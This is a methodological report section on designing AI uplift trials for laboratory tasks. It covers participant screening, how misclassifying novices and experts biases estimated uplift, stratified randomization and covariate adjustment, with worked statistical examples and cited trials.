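A screening test should sample the skills the trial depends on. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. In their judgment, based on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists, a beginner can pick up manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure in order and on time, or to spot common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory takes months to years,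 and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. If a trial asks people to follow written instructions at a bench, its screening test should include pipetting and timing, because a quiz about cell theory would reveal little about those skills.

Poorly matched screening questions can also exclude qualified people. In *Weak Programmers Need Not Apply, LLMs Welcome!*, Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2026) re-examined a survey of 1,048 people who said they coded regularly. The survey team had excluded 86 of them for failing at least one of four screening questions, two about code and two attention checks. Ryan and colleagues judged from the excluded people's other answers that up to 86% of them were probably real developers. Fifty-one had failed the same code question, which was written in a style that people who work in Python or database languages may never use.

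A trial team should try its screening questions on people whose skill it already knows. In *Do you really code?* (2021), Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues started with 16 questions meant to be quick for programmers and hard for everyone else. They gave the questions to programmers and non-programmers, paid some people to try to cheat, and ended up recommending six of the questions. Of 52 people they tested from an online work platform who said they could program, 42% scored below the weakest programmer whose skill the researchers had verified.

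For novices, the pilot has to include people just above and just below the team's intended cutoff. The invented test below shows why. The percentages are the share of each group that would answer correctly.

| Item | Never worked in a laboratory | One laboratory course | A year at the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: work out how much water dilutes 1 ml tenfold | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Easy: say why people change pipette tips between samples | 50% | 90% | 100% |
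| Easy: say why an experiment includes a plate with no bacteria added | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Hard: name the fault behind a smeared gel in a photograph | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Hard: find the mistake in the notes of a failed experiment | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Hard: choose the next step when the standard fix has failed | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| **Average score on the easy items** | 1.1 of 3 | 2.4 of 3 | 2.9 of 3 |
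| **Average score on the hard items** | 0.15 of 3 | 0.2 of 3 | 1.2 of 3 |

On the hard items alone, about 86% of people who had never worked in a laboratory would score zero, as would about 81% of those who had taken a course. A team using only those items would conclude that the two groups were equally inexperienced, although the second knows much more about basic laboratory work. The easy items separate these groups well but barely distinguish people who have taken a course from those with a year of practice. Feigenspan and colleagues had a similar problem with a task they included to find unusually experienced students. Only 11 of the 78 students who attempted it solved it, so it couldn't rank the rest.

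The pilot determines the cut-off, and any cut-off will misclassify some people. Suppose the team wants only people who have never worked in a laboratory, and it uses the easy items. If it turns away everyone with two or more correct answers, it removes about 90% of the people who took a course, but also 30% of the true beginners. If it turns away only people who get all three right, it loses 4% of the true beginners but lets in half of the people who took a course. A longer test would reduce both errors. The beginners who are turned away will also tend to be the quickest thinkers, so a strict cut-off can leave a trial with novices who are less able than typical people without laboratory experience.

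Requiring a perfect score on a long test can exclude real experts from an expert tier. Ryan and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers gave seven questions to 260 people who said they could program in node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Six of the questions came from Danilova and colleagues, and the seventh was on node.js. Only 55 people got all seven right. In the original work, one of the six questions had an error rate of 6% among real programmers. If all seven had that error rate, independently, about 35% of real programmers would miss at least one. At that rate, 55 perfect scores would suggest only about 85 real node.js programmers among the 260, so most of the failures probably did reflect missing skill.

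Participants should take the test before the team assigns them to an arm. People who know they won't get the AI system may not try as hard, and removing people after assignment can make the two arms less comparable.

The test must also avoid teaching the skill. If beginners can learn to pipette in days with supervision, a long practical test with a helpful instructor gives them a good part of that training. Even a written question about contamination can prompt people to look it up. Both arms take the same test, so the comparison between them stays fair, but the participants are no longer quite the beginners the entry rule describes. Teams can limit this by keeping the test short, using materials that don't appear in the trial and never giving out the answers. Hong and colleagues used a 30-point experience score and a reasoning test, neither of which gives participants practice at the bench.

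AI has made unsupervised tests much less useful for expert tiers. Ryan and colleagues gave the six questions from Danilova and colleagues to five language models. All five models answered five questions correctly, and three also got the sixth. Time limits used to help, and *Testing Time Limits in Screener Questions for Online Surveys with Programmers* (2022) found that they could make the questions quicker without making them unreliable. *Robust Methods for Developer Screening in Rapidly Evolving AI Contexts* (Naiakshina, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) studied 74 people, comparing programmers with non-programmers, some of whom could use ChatGPT. Questions that relied on a still image no longer kept ChatGPT users out, but audio questions with a strict time limit still did. Uplift trials that test people in a supervised room can take away their phones instead.

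### What specialists scored on virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices, also shows how much an expert label can leave out about a person's skill. Götting and colleagues published the 322-question test in 2025. They gave expert virologists questions in their self-declared specialties and let them use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them.

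The virologists' 22% score looks worse than it is because of how the test is scored. Each question lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for picking every correct one and no incorrect ones. If each question had five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get only about 22% of the questions right. Someone who was right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, would get 5%. Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 5% without AI, despite having more time per question than the experts, so the virologists' training did separate them from beginners as a group.

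Virologists averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but about one in seventeen scored at least as well as o3, or roughly twice the average. Expert status was a poor guide to individual scores, and a trial that placed all of these people in a single expert tier would miss the differences between them. Some of the spread may come from the questions, since good laboratories can fix the same problem differently but the answer key accepts only one set of answers. Virologists also normally ask colleagues and run another experiment when something fails, and the test allowed neither.

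The low average matters for trials that compare novices with experts. Zhang and colleagues' novices beat the virologists' scores with AI, but those scores depend on which virologists took the test and how Götting and colleagues scored the questions. To claim that its novices reached expert level, a team needs to give experts the trial's task under the same conditions. That costs more than checking doctorates, and virologists who can spare several days for it are hard to find.

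## What sorting errors do to the estimated uplift

Any entry rule lets in some people who don't belong, because they misjudged or hid their skill. The invented example in this section shows how those people change a trial's result.

A team wants novices for a trial with a pass-or-fail laboratory task. Of its 1,000 applicants, 500 are true novices and 500 have real laboratory experience. The entry rule admits 96% of the novices (480 people) and 24% of the experienced applicants (120 people). The novice tier therefore has 600 people, of whom 120 (20%) are misclassified.

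The rule admits 24% of experienced applicants to the novice tier, where they make up 20% of participants. The second figure depends on who applies. With 800 experienced applicants, as a biology department might supply, the same rule would have admitted 192 of them alongside 192 novices, so half the tier would be misclassified. With only 100, the share would be about 11%. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, draws the same distinction for economists who use AI models to label their data, and shows that the damage from labeling errors depends on the makeup of the groups. If a team publishes its screening test's error rates but doesn't describe its applicants, readers can't work out how much of the tier is misclassified.

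### A diluted novice tier

Suppose AI access raises the success rate of true novices from 10% to 20%, and that of experienced people from 50% to 55%. If 20% of the people in the novice tier are actually experienced, the control arm succeeds 18% of the time (80% of 10% plus 20% of 50%) and the AI arm 27% of the time.

| People in the tier | Control arm | AI arm | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
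| True novices only | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| 20% misclassified | 18% | 27% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| 50% misclassified | 30% | 37.5% | 7.5 points | 1.25 |
| Experienced people only | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 1.1 |

When 20% of the tier are misclassified experienced participants, the risk difference falls by a tenth, but the risk ratio loses half of its excess over 1. The risk ratio is more sensitive because it gives more weight to people who would have succeeded anyway, whereas the risk difference weights all participants equally. In the control arm, the experienced participants account for 10 of every 18 successes.

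Because of the sorting error, a company that read this trial would overestimate the share of novices who could complete the task with AI, at 27% instead of 20%. It would also underestimate the effect of AI, concluding that it multiplies novices' success rate by 1.5 when it doubles it.

Misclassification can raise the risk difference. Among the sixty volunteers in the example that opened this report, beginners gained 15 points from the chatbot and people with a year in a laboratory gained 30. If a fifth of the "beginners" had been experienced, their tier's measured gain would have risen to 18 points and its risk ratio would have fallen from 4 to 2.3. So a team can't call its estimate conservative just because some experienced people were counted as beginners.

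### What randomization still guarantees

The team sorted people before assigning them to arms, so about 60 of the 120 misclassified participants end up in each arm. The arms are equally experienced on average, and the estimate of 9 points is valid for the 600 people enrolled. It is the average of a 10-point gain for 480 of them and a 5-point gain for the other 120.

The error comes when the team reports 9 points as the uplift for novices, or when a reader applies it to a population with no experienced people. Medical researchers face the same problem when they apply a result from one group of patients to another. *Improving subgroup analysis using methods to extend inferences to specific target populations* (2024) describes a cancer trial in which the benefit of adding the drug panitumumab to chemotherapy depended on a gene in the patient's tumour. The average benefit in such a trial applies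 only to groups of patients with a similar mix of that gene's variants.

Recruiting more people doesn't remove the bias from sorting errors. With 600 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the risk difference runs from about 2 to 16 points, so an error of one point hardly matters. With 60,000 participants, it would run from 8.3 to 9.7 points and exclude the true value for novices. Farahat found the same problem in 35,618 job advertisements that a language model had labelled as remote or not. Across 200 resampled datasets, the confidence interval for the pay gap never contained the corrected figure. Uplift trials are far smaller, so for the risk difference, sampling error will usually be the larger problem. The bias matters more for the risk ratio, whose interval in the 600-person trial runs from about 1.1 to 2.0, with the true value at the very edge.

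### Differences between tiers shrink

Now suppose the team also recruits an expert tier under a separate rule, and 20% of that tier are novices. The expert tier's success rate rises from 42% to 48% with AI, a gain of 6 points instead of the true 5. The novice tier gains 9 points instead of 10. The measured gap in uplift between novices and experienced people is therefore 3 points instead of the true 5.

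A short derivation gives the general rule. Let *N* be the uplift of true novices and *E* the uplift of true experts, both as risk differences. Let *p* be the share of the novice tier who are really experts, and *q* the share of the expert tier who are really novices. Each tier's uplift is a weighted average:

- Novice tier: (1 − *p*)*N* + *pE*
- Expert tier: *qN* + (1 − *q*)*E*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − *p* − *q*)(*N* − *E*), so the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *p* − *q*. Here that factor is 0.6, which reduces a true gap of 5 points to 3. If *p* and *q* add up to 1, as they would if the team had sorted people by coin flip, the observed gap disappears, and if they add up to more than 1, it reverses. The rule holds for differences in averages, including the difference between the control arms' success rates (42% minus 18% is 24 points, against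 a true gap of 40), but not for risk ratios.

Farahat credits this result to the economist Dennis Aigner, who showed in 1973 that errors in a yes-or-no variable shrink its estimated effect.

A smaller gap is much harder to detect. With perfect sorting and equal tiers, the team would need about 9,400 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. With 20% of each tier misclassified, it would need about 29,000. Amazon's trial, the largest described so far, had 527. McCaslin and colleagues ask teams to state what their uplift trial does and doesn't have the statistical power to show, and trials will often have the power to show very little about differences between tiers.

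*Central masked adjudication of stroke diagnosis at trial entry offered no advantage* (Godolphin, Hepburn and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in data from a 4,011-patient stroke trial of the drug glyceryl trinitrate. Local doctors had classified the type of stroke correctly in 98% of cases, so the researchers simulated up to 20 times as many errors. They also changed some outcomes so that the drug helped patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery and harmed those with bleeding in the brain. The added errors barely changed the estimate for all patients together. But the estimated harm to patients with bleeding shrank from a 34% increase in the odds of a worse outcome to 8%, and the median p-value for the difference in effect between stroke types rose from 0.009 to 0.25. The estimate for patients with blocked arteries changed much less because that group was more than five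 times as large, so the errors diluted it less.

The overall result held in that simulation because every patient stayed in the trial whichever label they got. An uplift trial that enrols both tiers and pools them has the same protection, but one that admits only novices does not, because sorting errors change who is in it.

With three tiers, the effect of misclassification is less predictable. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* notes that when a variable has several categories, even errors unrelated to the outcome can move the estimate for one category away from zero. For example, a middle tier of biology students could look more or less affected by AI than it is, depending on whether the people wrongly placed in it are mostly novices or mostly experts.

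### When the misclassified people are unusual

The shrinkage rule assumes that misclassified people are typical of the group they really belong to, but often they won't be. Suppose the 120 experienced people who got into the novice tier are the weakest of the experienced applicants, and AI raises their success rate from 30% to 45%. The novice tier then goes from 14% to 25%, a gain of 11 points, compared with the 9 the rule predicts. If they are instead skilled people who lied about their experience, they may succeed nearly every time with or without AI, and the tier's gain falls towards 8 points.

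In Farahat's data, which jobs the language model missed mattered more than how many it missed. The model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, because well-paid jobs tend to have long advertisements that mention remote work only once. The estimated pay gap for remote work was nearly 40% too low. When Farahat kept the number of missed jobs the same but chose them at random, about two thirds of the bias went away.

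For self-ratings, we can estimate how far the simple rule is off. If a team splits people into halves by self-rating, Zell and Krizan's correlation of .29 implies that *p* and *q* are each about 41%. Under the rule, the measured gap would then be 18% of the true gap. But the people most likely to be put in the wrong half are those near the middle, who differ less from the half they join. If uplift changes steadily with skill and both skill and self-ratings follow a bell curve, the measured gap would be 29% of the true gap. Either way, a true gap of 5 points would show up as about 1 point.

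### Skill recorded after assignment

So far, the sorting errors have been the same in both arms. They can differ when a team records skill after assignment, because the AI may already have changed participants' answers.

The same 600 people are split into two arms, each with 240 true novices and 60 experienced people. Suppose the team asks them about their skill at the end of the trial. Everyone in the control arm answers accurately. In the AI arm, 48 of the 240 novices completed the task, and 24 of those 48 now feel competent enough to describe themselves as experienced.

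| Tier, by answers at the end | Control arm | AI arm | Apparent uplift | True uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Novices" | 24 of 240 (10%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 1 point | 10 points |
| "Experienced" | 30 of 60 (50%) | 57 of 84 (68%) | 18 points | 5 points |
| Everyone | 54 of 300 (18%) | 81 of 300 (27%) | 9 points | 9 points |

Only 24 people changed their answer, but the trial now appears to show that AI barely helps novices and helps experienced people a lot, which is the reverse of the truth. The overall result is still correct.

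Sorting errors can also make AI appear to harm experts. If a fifth of the novices in the AI arm called themselves experienced, whether or not they had succeeded, the "experienced" tier would score 39% with AI and 50% without it.

Fujita and Hattori (2026) prove the general point in *When AI Generates Covariates*. When a team groups people by something it recorded after treatment, it compares people who would give a certain answer after using the AI with people who would give that answer after working without it. These may be different kinds of people, and randomization does not balance them. The shrinkage rule doesn't apply here, so the true gap may not be larger than the reported one. Active Site's trial of novices has some of this risk because some of its baseline surveys came in late.

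Early performance in the trial is an equally poor measure of baseline skill. At Los Alamos, the only person who failed the first day was in the control arm. If the chatbot helped a weak participant pass that day, those who passed in the AI arm were on average less skilled than those who passed in the control arm, and comparing the two groups on the second day would understate the chatbot's effect. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* makes the same objection to medical trials that form subgroups from what happened to patients during treatment, because such subgroups are unlikely to be alike at baseline, even on average.

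Skill can be measured before assignment instead, but the measurement may itself affect the results. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) examines whether asking a question first changes how people respond to the treatment. For example, beginners who do badly on a quiz might then rely more on the chatbot. If the early questions changed the pass-or-fail outcome of at most 5% of the people in each arm, the true gap between tiers could lie up to 10 points either side of the estimate, which is more than the 5-point gap in the example.

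This is a worst case, and Blackwell and colleagues cite political science experiments in which early questions made little difference. They also discuss a compromise in which researchers question a random half of participants before the treatment and the other half after it, then compare the two groups. For uplift trials, measuring skill before the treatment is still the better choice, because a question about courses taken is unlikely to change how someone handles a pipette a week later, but a week with a chatbot could easily change how skilled someone feels.

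### Cutting a continuous skill into two tiers

The example has treated people as either novices or experienced, but real skill is a matter of degree. Suppose instead that a perfect skill test gives scores from 0 to 100, with people spread evenly along the scale. The uplift from AI falls steadily from 12.5 points for someone who scores 0 to 2.5 points for someone who scores 100. A team that splits the scale at 50 gets the same averages as before, 10 points for novices and 5 for experienced people. Someone who scores 49 and someone who scores 51 both gain about 7.5 points from the AI, but the team would report a gain of 10 for the first and 5 for the second.

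The averages also depend on where the team cuts.

| Cut-off score | Average uplift below it | Average uplift above it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70 | 9 points | 4 points |

The AI and the people are the same in all these rows, yet two teams could correctly report "novice uplift" of 9 and 11 points.

Sorting participants into tiers by a cutoff score also loses information. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006) warned medical researchers that splitting a continuous measurement in two considerably reduces statistical power. If scores follow a bell curve and uplift changes steadily with skill, a cutoff at the middle discards about 36% of the information about how skill and uplift are related, so the team needs about 1.6 times as many participants to compensate. A cutoff that puts only 10% of people in the expert tier discards about two thirds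 of the information.

Their other objection is that a two-way split leaves residual confounding, meaning that the groups still differ in ways the analysis doesn't correct for. If, by chance, the novices in the AI arm scored around 40 and those in the control arm around 10, an analysis that classifies them all as "novices" will attribute the effect of that difference to the AI.

The worst option is to choose the cut-off that gives the most striking result. Royston and colleagues found that such "optimal" cut-offs lead to serious bias, and the biostatistics department at Vanderbilt University Medical Center warns that researchers can often find one cut-off that shows a positive relationship and another that shows a negative one. Trying several measures of skill, such as degrees, courses, weeks of practice and quiz scores, and reporting the strongest result creates the same problem. By Fujita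 and Hattori's calculation, doing this with ten unrelated measures, none of which matters, raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to 40%.

Categories are useful for making decisions and describing people. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, accept that doctors find it helpful to label a patient "hypertensive" or "obese". A trial team has to decide whom to admit, and company frameworks describe kinds of people, not scores. A team can use a cut-off for admission and still analyse the full score by estimating how uplift changes along the scale. Vanderbilt's statisticians recommend a flexible curve, although a trial with 150 people may have enough data to estimate little more than a straight line.

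A full score still contains measurement error. Fujita and Hattori show that random noise in a score flattens the estimated relationship between skill and uplift in proportion to the noise. If 30% of the variation in scores is noise, an uplift that falls by 1 point for every 10 points of skill will appear to fall by 0.7 points.

### Correcting the estimate

A team that knows how many people it misclassified can undo much of the bias. To find out, it can measure skill again in a random validation subsample of participants, using a better but more expensive method, such as an hour at the bench in front of an examiner. The subsample should include people from both tiers. In Farahat's case, checking only the jobs the model had labelled remote would have found few mistakes, because the damage came from the remote jobs it had missed. The examiner shouldn't know how participants did in the trial.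 The test should take place before assignment, for the reasons above.

In the example, dividing the observed gap by 1 − *p* − *q* gives 3 ÷ 0.6, which recovers the true 5 points. The two equations for the tiers also give each group's own uplift:

- *N* = (0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 6) ÷ 0.6 = 10 points
- *E* = (0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 9) ÷ 0.6 = 5 points

The accuracy of the corrected figures depends on the estimates of *p* and *q*. If the examiner tests 60 people from a tier and finds 12 misclassified, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 12% to 32%. If both tiers were at the low end of that range, the corrected gap would be 3.9 points, and at the high end it would be 8.2. The method also fails if the misclassified people are unusual. In that case, Farahat recommends using the outcomes of the people in the validation subsample directly, which avoids assuming that the misclassified people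 are typical.

The better measure may have errors too. An hour-long bench test, for example, probably measures pipetting well but troubleshooting poorly. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet, advises researchers who calibrate against an imperfect instrument to add a sensitivity analysis showing how the result changes under other assumptions, and the same advice applies here.

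If a trial enrolled only people classified as novices, its result shows that 0.8*N* + 0.2*E* equals 9 points, but without an expert tier to estimate *E*, researchers can't solve for *N*. They can still report a range. If experienced people gain between 0 and 20 points from AI, true novices gain between about 6 and 11, which is precise enough for most readers.

Correcting for sorting errors doesn't restore lost precision. Dividing the gap by 0.6 also divides its standard error by 0.6, so a result that was not statistically significant remains non-significant. Wan, Titman and Jaki (2017), in *Subgroup analysis of treatment effects for misclassified biomarkers with time-to-event data*, simulated medical trials that sorted patients with an imperfect test and then corrected for its errors. With 500 patients in each randomized group, the trials detected a modest difference between the two kinds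 of patient 43% of the time with a perfect test and 17% of the time with a test that classified 80% of each kind correctly. The corrected estimates were right on average but much more spread out.

Wan and colleagues also applied their method to a real trial of a kidney cancer drug with 343 patients. They assumed that the blood test used to define the subgroups caught 95% of patients with high levels of a certain protein and gave a correct negative result for 90% of the others. With the correction, the estimated difference between the subgroups grew from −0.53 to −0.72 (on the logarithmic scale that survival studies use), and its p-value fell from 0.06 to 0.04. So the result passed the usual threshold for significance because of error rates that the researchers had assumed. An uplift team that corrects its results should publish the uncorrected ones beside them.

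Reporting results at several cut-offs takes less work and needs no validation data. If the uplift for "novices" is 11, 10 and 9 points at three cut-offs that the team fixed in advance, readers can see the trend and that the choice of cut-off matters little. If it is 15, 2 and 9, either the result depends on who counts as a novice or the tiers are too small to show whether it does. The team should also decide beforehand whether to compare tiers by risk difference or risk ratio, because *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* warns that the two can give very different answers about whether subgroups differ.

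Even when the measure of skill is nearly worthless, a team may be able to learn whether AI helps some people more than others by comparing the spread of results in the two arms. If it does, results in the AI arm will often be more or less spread out than those in the control arm. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) tested this approach in simulations. When the recorded characteristic contained no information about the true one, only tests that compared the spread of outcomes reliably detected that effects differed. These tests can't show who gains more. They also need a graded outcome, such as a score out of 100, because the spread of pass-or-fail results depends entirely on the success rate.

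## Assigning participants at random within skill groups

A team can measure skill well and still end up with arms that differ in skill. Suppose ten people join a small trial, four of them with laboratory experience, and the team picks five at random for the AI arm. Of the 252 possible picks, 120 put two experienced people in each arm, 120 put three in one arm and one in the other, and 12 put all four in the same arm. The split is uneven slightly more than half the time.

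As with the sixty volunteers, an uneven split can make a useless chatbot look effective or harmful, and in a trial this small the false gap can be large. If experienced people succeed 50% of the time and beginners 10%, the expected gap between the arms is 16 points with a three-one split and 32 points with a four-nil split.

Stratified randomization prevents this. The team first sorts people into skill groups, called strata, and then assigns them at random within each group. Here it would draw two of the four experienced people and three of the six beginners for the AI arm. Each of the 120 possible assignments splits both groups evenly between the arms, and all are equally likely. OpenAI did this in 2024 when it assigned experts and students to arms separately.

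### From the skill score to the analysis

The team measures skill before assigning anyone to an arm, then uses the results to divide participants into skill groups, for example with a cut-off score.

In most medical trials, patients arrive one at a time and researchers don't know how many will fall into each stratum, so they write a separate assignment list for each stratum in small blocks. In an uplift trial, a block of four would hold two AI places and two control places in one of six possible orders, chosen at random, and each new beginner would take the next place on the beginners' list. Within each stratum, the arms are equal in size after every complete block and never differ by more than two people. Staff who know the block size can predict the last place in a block, so teams often vary the size and keep it secret.

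If an uplift trial enrols everyone before it starts, the team can use a simpler method. They can rank people by score, pair those with adjacent scores and toss a coin to split each pair between the groups. *Stratification in Randomised Clinical Trials for Rare Diseases and Analysis of Covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2024) points out that early animal experimenters could match their groups' averages because all the animals were there at the outset, which is rarely true of patients.

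The last step is to include the strata in the analysis. The simplest way is to calculate the uplift in each stratum and average the results, weighted by stratum size. For the sixty volunteers, ignoring experience gave an uplift of 20 points with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 43. Averaging over the two strata also gives 20 points, but the interval runs from about 1 to 39. It is narrower because the analysis no longer treats the difference between beginners and experienced people as noise.

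In *Handling misclassified stratification variables in the analysis of randomised trials*, Louise Yelland and colleagues (2023) simulated the effect of stratifying randomisation but leaving the strata out of the analysis. Each trial had 1,000 people, 1% of them in the wrong stratum. When average outcomes in the two strata differed by one standard deviation, an analysis that included the strata detected a real effect 88% of the time, compared with 83% for one that left them out. When the strata differed by three standard deviations, a deliberately extreme case, detection was about 86% with the strata included and 37% without them.

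Trials that stratify often ignore the strata in their main comparison. Sullivan, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Categorisation of continuous covariates for stratified randomisation*, found 32 recent trials in leading medical journals that had stratified on a continuous measure such as age, and ten of them did this.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a reliable method for analyzing pass-or-fail results in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). In an uplift trial, the team fits a model that predicts success from a participant's arm and skill. It uses the model to predict every participant's chance of success with AI, whichever arm they were in, and averages the predictions. It then does the same without AI and subtracts the second average from the first to get the risk difference.

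Odds ratios can mislead when comparing beginners with a mixed sample, because they can differ even when the AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same amount. In the FDA's example, a drug raises the success rate from 33.3% to 80% in half the patients and from 4% to 25% in the other half. The odds ratio is 8 in each half but 4.8 in all patients together, although nothing is wrong with the trial. Risk differences and risk ratios don't have this problem.

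### When stratifying gains little

Stratifying matters less than its popularity suggests if the analysis includes the skill score anyway. Senn and colleagues calculated that when the score follows a bell curve, chance imbalance raises the variance of the estimated effect by an average factor of 1 + 1/(*N* − 4) in a trial of *N* people with equal arms. Stratifying at the median shrinks the 1/(*N* − 4) term to about 36% of its size.

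| Participants | Added variance, simple randomization | Added variance, stratified at the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 6% |
| 16 | 8% | 3% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Except in the very smallest trials, the loss from simple randomization is about the same as losing one participant. Senn and colleagues conclude that stratifying may be worthwhile in a trial of 16 people but has almost no benefit in a large one. Their formulas are for graded outcomes, so they are only a guide for pass-or-fail tasks.

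Adjusting for the score in the analysis matters much more than stratifying by it. Adjusting for a score that has a correlation of *r* with the outcome removes a fraction *r*² of the variance. A score with a correlation of .54, like the programming students' judgment of their own experience, would remove 29% of the variance. A correlation of .29, the average for self-ratings, would remove 8%, and the .14 that Feigenspan and colleagues found for courses taken would remove 2%. A team with a poor measure gains little from stratifying or adjusting. *Stratified Randomization for Clinical Trials* (1999) finds that stratifying helps trials of under 400 patients only when the factor has a large effect on the outcome.

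Stratifying balances the arms less well when there are too many strata. Five yes-or-no questions about a participant (a science degree, a laboratory course, bench work, coding, regular chatbot use) make 32 strata. In a trial of 60 people, most strata would hold one, two or three people, too few to fill a block of four. Therneau simulated 100-person trials in *How many Stratification Factors is "Too Many" to Use* and found that using 32 strata lost about half of the benefit for any one characteristic. With eleven yes-or-no characteristics, stratifying balanced the arms no better than coin tosses. Therneau's rule of thumb is that half the benefit is gone when there is one stratum for every two participants.

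Too many strata also weaken the analysis, because a stratum whose members all happen to be in one arm adds nothing to the comparison. *Stratification Can Reduce Statistical Power*, from SWOG, a US network that runs cancer trials, reports simulations of an 84-person trial. Stratifying on one or two factors reduced power only slightly, but four factors cut it from about 88% to 75%, and six cut it to 55%.

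A team with several measures can instead use minimization, which assigns each new participant to the arm with fewer similar people. Suppose the next volunteer is a beginner with a science degree who has never used a chatbot. The AI arm already has 12 beginners, 9 people with science degrees and 5 who are new to chatbots, a total of 26. The control arm has 11, 10 and 7, a total of 28, so the volunteer joins the AI arm. In Therneau's simulations, this method lost only about 20% of its efficiency for one characteristic when it also had to balance eleven others. But anyone who knows the counts can predict the next assignment, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises against such deterministic rules in its *Guideline on adjustment for baseline covariates in clinical trials* (2015). In the same simulations, following the rule 90% of the time and doing the opposite otherwise kept most of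 the balance, while following it two thirds of the time lost much of it.

Researchers can also combine the measures into one score and stratify on that. Senn and colleagues suggest building the score from earlier trials' data. Uplift researchers mostly lack such data, so for now they would have to choose each measure's weight by judgment.

### Adjusting for the full score

A team that groups participants by score can still adjust for the original score in its analysis. None of the 32 trials in Sullivan and colleagues' review did so. In their simulations of 200-person trials, with a strong straight-line relationship between score and outcome, the standard error was 0.154 when adjusting for two score categories and 0.138 when adjusting for the score itself. A team using categories would need about a quarter more participants to match that precision. When the relationship curved steeply upwards,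 the standard errors were 0.210 for categories, 0.181 for a straight line and under 0.15 for flexible curves. Categories gave more precise results only when outcomes jumped exactly at the cut-off, which rarely happens with real skill.

Guidance differs on how to adjust for the baseline score. The EMA recommends a simple form, either a straight line or a few categories, when little is known about how the score relates to the outcome. Sullivan and colleagues advise against categories and prefer flexible curves. Senn and colleagues would always include the score, and say that adding the stratum as well usually makes little difference. For an uplift trial with 150 people, a straight line is a reasonable default, and the team can check afterwards whether a curve changes the result.

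The regulators agree more closely on timing, as both want researchers to name the measures and the method before seeing any results. If the arms differ on a measure that the researchers had not planned to use, the EMA advises leaving it out of the main analysis and checking separately whether it affects the result.

Adjustment doesn't fully protect a trial from bias caused by dropouts. Sullivan and colleagues simulated trials in which the treatment helped high scorers more, 30% of the outcomes were missing, and the chance of a missing outcome depended on both score and arm. Every method they tried underestimated the average effect, by 15% to 49%. A laboratory trial lasting weeks could easily meet all these conditions, because frustrated beginners may quit sooner without a chatbot to help them.

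### People in the wrong stratum

Staff may learn after randomization that a participant on the beginners' list once spent a summer working in a laboratory. Yelland, Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *Applying the intention-to-treat principle in practice*, advise leaving her in her assigned arm. The team should keep the original record, because it shows how she was assigned, and note her correct experience separately for the analysis. Undoing the assignment risks bias, because staff may look harder for errors among people whose arm they would like to change. It also tends to cause new errors. In one trial, a staff member asked to undo an assignment from the wrong stratum's list, but another participant had already taken the next place, so reusing or skipping the freed place would have disturbed the list.

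If a participant's summer in the laboratory makes her ineligible for the trial, the advice is still to keep her and collect her results, unless the trial has planned an unbiased way to exclude people, such as a panel that reviews everyone's pre-assignment status without knowing their arms.

If a participant was placed in the wrong stratum, the team must decide which stratum to use for her in the analysis. The FDA accepts either the original or the corrected one if the team chooses in advance. The 2023 simulations by Yelland and colleagues support using the corrected stratum for more power, but only if staff are equally likely to discover errors in both arms. Otherwise, the original stratum is safer.

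This matters for uplift trials because staff may read the AI arm's chat transcripts, where people mention their old jobs, but have nothing similar for the control arm. In the simulations, 20% of people were in the wrong stratum, errors were three times as common in one stratum as in the other, and staff found three times as many errors in one arm as in the other. Using the corrected strata raised the false positive rate from 5% to 9% when the strata differed by one standard deviation, and to 31% when they differed by three. A team can avoid the problem by checking everyone in the same way, for example against CVs, and ignoring what it learns from transcripts.

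Even plain factual questions can put participants in the wrong stratum. In an Australian trial of diet advice for 641 pregnant women, the researchers stratified the women by asking whether they had already had a pregnancy of at least 20 weeks. Medical records later showed that 23 women (3.6%) had answered wrongly. Correcting the strata changed the estimated effect on birthweight only from −81 to −78 grams. Errors this rare hardly affect the overall result, but when 20% of people in the simulated trials were in the wrong stratum, the power to detect a difference in effect between strata fell from 88% to about 40%.

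### Working both with and without AI

A team can have each person work in both conditions, as ten of Zhang and colleagues' novices did, instead of balancing skill between arms. In a crossover trial, half the participants, chosen at random, do one task with AI and then another without it, and the other half do the reverse. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (2015) notes that the design can match the precision of an ordinary trial with half the participants or fewer. If the correlation between a person's two results is *r*, the crossover needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as the ordinary trial. With a correlation of .5, a crossover with 40 people can be as precise as an ordinary trial with 160.

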